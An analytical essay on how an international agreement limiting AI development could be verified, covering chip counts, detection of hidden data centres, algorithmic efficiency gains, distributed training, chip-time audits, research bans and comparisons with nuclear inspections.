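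Sales records should also help find clusters too small to stand out in satellite images. Scher and colleagues rate supply-chain tracking as very useful to international verifiers for clusters as small as 16 H100-equivalents, but give satellites that rating only down to 10,000. These ratings are judgements rather than test results, and the supply-chain rating for small clusters looks optimistic. The same researchers rate supply-chain tracking as only somewhat useful at 100 chips and below for a government searching its own territory. Smugglers' shell companies already buy in small lots from resellers, whose records are the worst.

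The draft also argues that even a secret government project has probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. This is plausible for projects that already exist, since few governments expected anyone to count chips. The argument is weaker for a government that sees an agreement coming, because it could buy chips through front companies for a year or two beforehand.

Inspectors need to know where the chips are before they can check what the chips compute, and pings would not locate chips whose owners refused to take part.

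There is a good case for starting with chips, particularly when looking for small clusters. The serious weakness is that the companies and governments that hold the sales records may be the ones cheating. A satellite's owner can photograph a suspect site without anyone's permission. Sales records therefore work best against private smugglers, and satellite images are most valuable when a government is hiding something big.

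### The 4.5 million chips without a named owner

Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's data to draw up a balance for the whole world:

**20.2 million chips produced − 15.7 million traced to an owning company = 4.5 million**

The data list about 1.12 million of the remaining chips as belonging to China as a whole. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these 3.36 million too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

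That figure roughly limits how large a hidden cluster could be. If all million chips were in one place and each equalled an H100, the site would be slightly smaller than Colossus 2. Such a site is very unlikely, because it would use about as much power as a large city and many people would notice it.

The ceiling depends heavily on how many of the 4.5 million chips investigators can trace. Tracing 90% would leave 450,000, and tracing half would leave 2.25 million. The production total is also an estimate. If it were 5% too low, the balance would omit another million chips.

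The balance gives little information about smaller clusters. A million chips could fill one site, 100 sites with 10,000 chips each, or 1,000 sites with 1,000 each. Any one of those sites could be used to break the draft's ban within two weeks.

Tracing a chip to an owner also doesn't establish where the chip is. Megaspeed, for example, was a known buyer. A government could also take chips from a large company whose purchases were fully recorded. If it took 1% of the 15.7 million traced chips, it would have 157,000. To rule that out, inspectors would have to visit the owners' data centres and compare the chips' serial numbers with the sales records.

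### How small a data centre can be and still stand out

Investigators would have to look for the remaining chips in buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the available methods at several sizes and listed the access that each requires. Their findings for a site whose owner is not trying to hide it are roughly as follows:

| Method | Access needed | 10,000 H100-equivalents (10 MW) | 1,000 (1 MW) | 100 (100 kW) |
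|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | None | Cooling towers or large chillers stand out on a small building | Chillers resemble those on a hospital or hotel | Ordinary air-conditioning units |
| Aircraft and drones | Permission to fly over | The same features in more detail | Some doubtful cases become clearer | Nothing distinctive |
| Electricity records | Help from the power company | Steady load, like a smelter or Bitcoin mine | Steady load, like a large hospital | Lost among ordinary businesses |
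| Permits, sales records and informants | Varies | Many traces | Fewer traces | Fewest traces |

All of these signs are stronger at a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, or about 100 MW, which would be difficult to hide even with deliberate effort. An entire installation of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container.

The limit is roughly 10,000 chips because of cooling. Cooling towers become economic only above 5–10 MW, and in the United States 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. Ten thousand H100s fit into about 2,000 square metres, and a row of towers would attract more attention beside a building that small than beside a large one.

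The main test of this limit used a computer program that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centres in images. It found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below 10 MW, which had capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Four buildings are a small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 is based on this analysis alone. Intelligence agencies with better images may be able to find smaller sites.

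The limit is actually in megawatts, and newer chips do more computation per megawatt. At the ratio in the earlier example of a 100 MW building, 10 MW can run enough Nvidia B200s to match about 13,000 H100s. The largest data centre that can escape notice will therefore be capable of more computation over time, even if detection stays as good as it is now.

Deliberate concealment makes every method less reliable. A site can generate its own electricity, for example, to stay out of the power company's records. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owners were trying to hide them, though they stress how uncertain this range is. Scher and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful, calling sites with 100,000 chips easy to find and those with 10,000 probably fairly easy, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000. Their agreement,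 however, would require countries to declare clusters of 16 chips, which is over 600 times smaller than a site that satellites can reliably find.

### Inspections, records and people who talk

Weak detection methods can work better together. Suppose analysts flag 1,000 buildings in satellite images, one of which is a secret data centre. If electricity records rule out 90% of the others, inspectors have about 100 left, which they could visit in a few months. The records would rule out fewer buildings if many looked suspicious in both the images and the records, as Bitcoin mines would.

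*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and co-authors, proposes combining several verification methods. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's summary, production records and a register of chip locations would establish what should exist, while satellites, aircraft and signals intelligence would be used to look for undeclared sites. The proposal also includes interviews, legal protection for whistleblowers, and challenge inspections, which a country can demand at a place it suspects. Supplier records can reveal that chips are missing, and an informant may know where they are, but only an inspector at the site can confirm that they are there.

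A challenge inspection is useful only if the suspected country has to allow it. The draft models its version on the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members requested no challenge inspections in its first 25 years. Under the draft, an executive council initially made up of the United States and China would approve inspections, and it would generally need consensus to act. If that rule applied to approving inspections, either country could block one on its own territory, much as North Korea refused an IAEA inspection in 1993.

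Whistleblowers can expose a hidden data centre without anyone's consent. Building and running one takes construction workers, cooling technicians, suppliers and researchers, and Scher and colleagues expect even a carefully divided state project to involve many people. If 500 people know enough to expose a project, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 39% in the first year and 78% over three years. With only 50 people, those chances fall to 5% and 14%.

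Those chances are invented, and the real ones would vary with the punishment for talking and with how strongly people felt about the danger. A worker who believed a secret project could kill everyone would have an unusually good reason to report it. The calculation also holds only if people decide independently, but a government that frightens one employee into silence has probably frightened the rest.

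The nuclear cases suggest that human sources deserve this emphasis. An exile group revealed Natanz, intelligence agencies reportedly had human sources on Fordow, and photographs from inside the building at Al Kibar showed that it was a reactor. Satellite images helped confirm or date the work in each case. At Yongbyon, where outsiders apparently had no informant, images alone did not reveal the first centrifuge hall.

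### A limit that inspectors could check

The gap between 16 chips and 10,000 exists partly because the draft is so strict. Other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison set higher limits. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would ban data centres faster than 10^19 FLOP a second, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would ban those above 10^20. At the H100's 16-bit speed, these limits correspond to about 10,000 and 100,000 chips. Satellites can find sites of that size if nobody hides them. Both proposals would also require licences for much smaller clusters, of about 100 and 1,000 chips, so they do not avoid the detection problem entirely.

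A higher limit is easier to verify but allows more powerful models, and it would become less effective as better algorithms reduced the number of chips needed for the same work. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues assume, work that takes 10,000 chips now would take about 3,300 in a year and 1,100 in two. If inspectors could only just detect dangerous sites at the start, they would soon have to distinguish them from buildings such as hospitals and hotels.

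The ban on research is meant to slow this down. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research, and would check on them through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Inspectors can't detect better algorithms by heat or serial number, so the research ban would probably be the hardest part of the agreement to verify.

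## Why knowing where chips are does not show how they are used

Even if inspectors could find every hidden data centre and map every AI chip in the world, they still wouldn't know whether anyone was breaking a limit on AI development. The owner of 10,000 H100s in a declared building could use them to answer customers' questions or to train a banned model, and the map would look the same either way.

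### A limit that better algorithms undermine

Some proposals limit the total computation that anyone may spend on training a model. If the limit is 10^26 FLOP and the chips run at 40% of about 10^15 FLOP a second, 10,000 H100s need most of a year to reach it:

**10^26 ÷ (10,000 × 0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 289 days**

(The draft agreement's figures imply 117 days, because they assume faster 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed.)

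Suppose that a year later, better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with a sixth of the computation. The same 10,000 chips could train that model in about 48 days, and the owner would stay far below the limit.

The sixfold rate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 standard tests into a single capability score for each model. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more computation, they fitted the equation

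**capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b**

where *k* measures how much extra computation helps and *b* measures the quality of the methods. They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family differ in size but share the same methods. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

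Ho and colleagues call this estimate highly uncertain. One Llama family implies a fourfold yearly gain and another a twentyfold gain, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. Progress was slower in the 2010s. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the computation needed to match a well-known image-recognition model fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months.

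| Yearly gain in efficiency | Source of the rate | Time needed after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 172 days | 102 days |
| 3-fold | The draft agreement | 96 days | 32 days |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 48 days | 8 days |
| 20-fold | Ho and colleagues, Llama 3.1 | 14 days | 17 hours |

Even the slowest rate in the table cuts the time by two-fifths in a year. At the sixfold rate, 278 chips could do two years from now what 10,000 can do today.

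Leading models may already fall below the limit in this example. In December, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Claude's developer, Anthropic, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Some of these models advanced the frontier, according to a statement by co-founder Sam McCandlish reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish said that a 10^26 threshold could miss capable models, and that Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June. At a sixfold yearly gain, lowering the threshold tenfold would offset about 15 months of progress.

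*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user replied that "most" means Anthropic's largest models may have used more. That's a fair correction, but a limit that only the largest models exceed still allows many capable ones.

Companies could instead agree on a limit more closely tied to capability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to use pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. The measure leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Inspectors would also have to test the model, and a list of chip locations would not help them do that.

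The IAEA doesn't have this problem with its significant quantity of 8 kg of plutonium. The amount that can sustain an explosive chain reaction depends on fixed physical properties, so bomb designers can't cut it sixfold every year. If they could, inspectors would have to look for 1.3 kg after one year and about 220 g after two, which would be hopeless at a plant like Rokkasho.

### One training run in many buildings

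During training, the chips repeatedly calculate small corrections to the model's internal numbers and share them with each other. This involves so much data that developers normally keep the chips close together. In distributed training, several sites each train a copy of the model and combine their corrections less often, so slower long-distance connections can be enough.

If a rule covered only sites with more than 1,000 chips, someone could avoid it by putting 500 H100s in each of 20 buildings. If the distance between buildings slowed training by a quarter, a 10^26 FLOP run would take 386 days instead of 289. After a sixfold gain in efficiency, training an equally capable model would take 64 days.

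The 25% figure is not a measurement. Harack, Trager and colleagues assume in *Verification for International AI Governance* that distributed training will lose very little efficiency, a deliberately pessimistic assumption. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several groups of about 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together. Developers have little reason to accept the inconvenience of distributed training while large runs are legal, so current practice is weak evidence of what someone evading a ban would do.

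A limit therefore has to apply to the whole run, and verifiers have to know which chips are working together, even across sites in different countries or owned by different companies. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) distinguishes this accounting problem from the problem of detecting a secret cluster. A complete map of chips would solve only the detection problem. Better algorithms create another difficulty because they change what a given amount of computation can achieve.

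### Running models and doing research

A limit on training also does not cover improvements that need no large training run. Daley points out that reasoning models can gain new capabilities when they use more computation to work on a question. The owner of a model trained within the limit could therefore make it more capable by giving it more chip time.

Research on better algorithms can also use few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or about 10^21 FLOP, for around half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Eight H100s can do that much computation in under four days, and inspectors could not reliably find so few chips. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers still need bigger clusters to test them, and controls on those clusters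 would slow research without stopping it.

If AI systems took over the research, a secret project would need chips and a capable model, but few or no human experts who might talk. A company could also switch its declared chips from serving customers to running AI systems that do research, without moving the chips.

A company could greatly change how it uses its chips without moving them, and satellites and pings could not detect the change. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a company that is racing ahead uses 66% of its computing to make its models more capable, while a company that has agreed to slow down uses 20% for this and 51% to serve customers.

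### Accounting for chip time

One way to check how chips are used is to have each owner record every job its chips run. The verifier checks the records, and the owner then has to show that the unexplained chip time is too little for a banned training run.

A data centre with 100,000 H100s provides 72 million chip-hours in 30 days, and a 10^26 FLOP run takes about 69 million. Dean and Larsen think thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies were trying hard to get round it. If the owner could misuse 6% of the chip time, that would be 4.3 million chip-hours a month, and reaching 10^26 FLOP would take 16 months. But the draft agreement bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, which the owner could reach in five days. Records accurate enough to enforce a 10^26 FLOP limit might therefore not be accurate enough to enforce a 10^24 FLOP limit.

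Dean and Larsen's proposal covers companies rather than rival governments. Each company would log and label its workloads and publish totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. They concede that their basic version, without the extra auditing, could not reliably verify a slowdown.

Even with honest records, it is hard to decide which work counts as advancing AI capabilities, because an experiment meant to make a model safer may also make it more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI. The simplest robust rule would be to count everything a company does, but that would discourage safety research.

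Some of this reporting has begun. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, gives a snapshot of how the company allocates its computing power and says outside evaluators will verify such figures.

However, outsiders may not be able to publish what they find. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to redact information that could help other developers. A foreign government would probably want to see that evidence before trusting the conclusions, but Anthropic would have even more reason to withhold it.

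### Re-running jobs and limiting connections

Verifiers can test an owner's records by rerunning a random sample of the declared jobs and comparing the results. The reruns would need to take place in a data centre that both sides trust, because the verifier wants an accurate result and the owner wants to keep its code and data secret.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, proposes a way to collect the evidence. Devices on the data centre's network cables calculate a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The verifier receives the hashes but can't reconstruct the data from them, and the data stays with the owner. Later the verifier picks hashes at random, and the owner has to load the matching data into an isolated computer system. The system reports only the kinds of facts both sides agreed on beforehand,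 such as whether the job used an approved model.

If one recorded job in 1,000 broke the rules, a random check of 3,000 jobs would have a 95% chance of including at least one violation. Inspectors would still have to recognise it and deal with false alarms, since a code that doesn't match could result from faulty software or a cosmic ray as well as cheating. The method covers only traffic that passes the devices, so inspectors would also have to guard the known cables and look for others.

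Verifiers could also limit how much data flows between groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and very slow ones to everything else. The chips could still run a model that answers users, because sending text takes little data, but they could not easily be combined with other groups for a large training run.

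Suppose a model has 100 billion internal numbers and each correction takes two bytes. A group of chips would have to send 200 GB every time it exchanged corrections with another group, which would take more than two days over a connection limited to 1 MB a second. If someone found a way to compress the corrections a hundredfold, it would take 33 minutes, so progress in distributed training could make the limit ineffective. The limit also does not prevent small experiments, since 128 H100s can perform 10^21 FLOP in about five and a half hours without exchanging data with any other chips.

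These checks differ in how soon anyone could use them:

| Check | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Records of chip time | Companies can already report totals | Auditing that can withstand deliberate cheating |
| Re-running declared jobs | The basic method and many of the components | A data centre that rival governments both trust |
| Limits on data flow | Equipment that probably needs only minor changes | Inspectors on site, and tests against evasion |
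| Secure processors beside each chip | Designs | Perhaps up to two years of design and testing |

Inspectors with physical access to a building can make up for some of the missing technology by watching who enters and checking how the cables run. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computation today, but that governments could after five years of serious effort. Their forecast is plausible for declared data centres, but it would not help governments that wanted an agreement next year.

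### Twenty-eight ways to check limits on research

The draft agreement's restrictions on research would need checks of their own. In June 2026 Scher catalogued 28 ways to verify such restrictions, or at least to support them:

- **Finding secret projects (8):** these include whistleblowers, intelligence work, interviews, international search warrants and sting operations.
- **Monitoring declared organisations (12):** inspectors could have AI systems screen code, place auditors in companies, monitor employees' devices and review research plans in advance.
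- **Checking declared chips (5):** inspectors could look for new methods in training code or screen what users ask models to do.
- **Keeping capable models and methods from spreading (3):** companies could, for example, protect their algorithms better.

Scher notes that five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense. Public orders from national leaders to obey the agreement, for example, might discourage secret projects but would not reveal them.

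Governments could quickly start using inspectors and whistleblower rewards to check how chips are used, because they already use both elsewhere. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. A US financial regulator offers whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Most checks on chip use, however, still need substantial development. Lie detection is available, but scientists haven't established that it is reliable for screening people.

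Code review and chip tracking would work together. A researcher who secretly found a better algorithm would still want a large cluster to exploit it. If inspectors reviewed all training code on the big declared clusters, they could notice an unpublished method. To avoid this, the researcher would have to use secret chips for the large run too, and secret chips are easier to find in large numbers.

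Scher guesses that a criminal ban would reduce the effort going into frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If algorithmic progress slowed to a tenth of its pace, the yearly gain would fall from sixfold to 1.2-fold. After a year, the 10,000 chips in the example would then need about 242 days instead of 48. So a research ban could do more to preserve a computing limit than a very accurate count of chips, even if some research continued.

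Governments could also use searches and device monitoring to suppress political opponents or legitimate science, as Scher acknowledges. Monitoring AI systems raises fewer privacy objections than monitoring human researchers, but people can easily copy AI systems and run small ones on ordinary computers. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest part of the problem and is uncertain whether countries could verify a research ban.

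### Arguments over the nuclear comparison

Many people have proposed an "IAEA for AI", but the idea also has many critics. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) writes that these critics usually point to differences in the technology, in enforcement and in the role of governments. Krawec cites the political scientist Michael Horowitz as one of them. An article by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn calls nuclear non-proliferation "the wrong framework" for governing AI.

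Krawec examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looked for an AI equivalent of each, without taking a side on whether to create such an agency for AI. Of the three she discusses in detail, she considers a shared database of public information the most feasible, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. She ranks voluntary reports by AI companies second. Lists of all the hardware in each data centre are the least feasible for now, because no international body can demand them.

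This approach is more useful than arguing about the whole agency, but it doesn't remove the critics' objection. A hardware list would help inspectors count chips, and a company would describe in its own report how it used them, but neither document would independently show what the chips had computed.

Daley explains that Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare technologies more precisely, by asking how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian use and how deeply the technology is integrated into civilian industry. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise. Biotechnology is much harder to control, because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may hold valuable trade secrets.

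Daley places AI computing between these cases. A large cluster is visible and depends on a narrow supply chain, but the same chips may serve customers, scientists and the military. Uranium enrichment also has civilian and military uses, but the material differs between them, and inspectors can measure whether it is enriched to 4% or 90%. Swipe samples can also reveal enrichment years later. A chip that has trained a banned model carries no comparable residue. Verifying how AI chips are used is therefore closer to verifying biotechnology than to verifying uranium enrichment.

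Inspectors need more access to tell how chips are being used, and that brings a risk of spying. Daley expects a cycle in which a government restricts inspections to protect its secrets, the other side becomes less certain and demands more access, and the first government becomes more worried. Better data analysis may not help, because it would let inspectors extract more secrets from the records as well as more evidence of cheating.

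Governments also disagree about how much uncertainty they can accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Instruments could help estimate the chance of missing a test, but politicians had to decide how high a chance to accept. Governments would face the same choice over the 6% of chip time in Dean and Larsen's proposal.

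Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more optimistic. He found no known major failure in the strongest verification system for each of three types of nuclear treaty, although these systems all grew out of weaker ones that had repeatedly missed undeclared sites. He concludes that governments should start with a limited system for AI and develop secure ways to check chips, which would reduce the main difficulties to a level that negotiators have managed before.

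Baker's advice to start early is sound, but his conclusion concerns training on thousands of specialised chips and doesn't cover small experiments. "No known major failure" also leaves out violations that nobody discovered. Iran's decision to stop applying the Additional Protocol in 2021 shows that a strong system works only while the state accepts it.

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari looked for patterns in an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Treaties between two parties used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time, while treaties with many parties used inspectors from an international institution 47.4% of the time. Those institutions were also eight to nine times as likely to use remote monitoring. The figures describe what governments agreed to, which isn't necessarily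 what worked best.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues see three ways AI differs from earlier cases. Inspectors would have to judge whether a capability was dangerous, which is harder than detecting a banned substance. They would have to revise their methods continually, because AI changes every 6 to 24 months. They would also be expensive to keep, because senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million a year, while international inspectors earn about $80,000–130,000.

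One recommendation for a treaty with many members is a new organisation that monitors computing continuously. Unusual data would automatically require it to send inspectors, because governments tend not to demand an inspection when the suspect has a powerful protector. An agreement between only the United States and China would more likely rely on the two countries' own inspectors, as the draft agreement does at the sites of its permitted training runs. Both governments would have to accept in advance that unusual data could lead to inspections of their own data centres.
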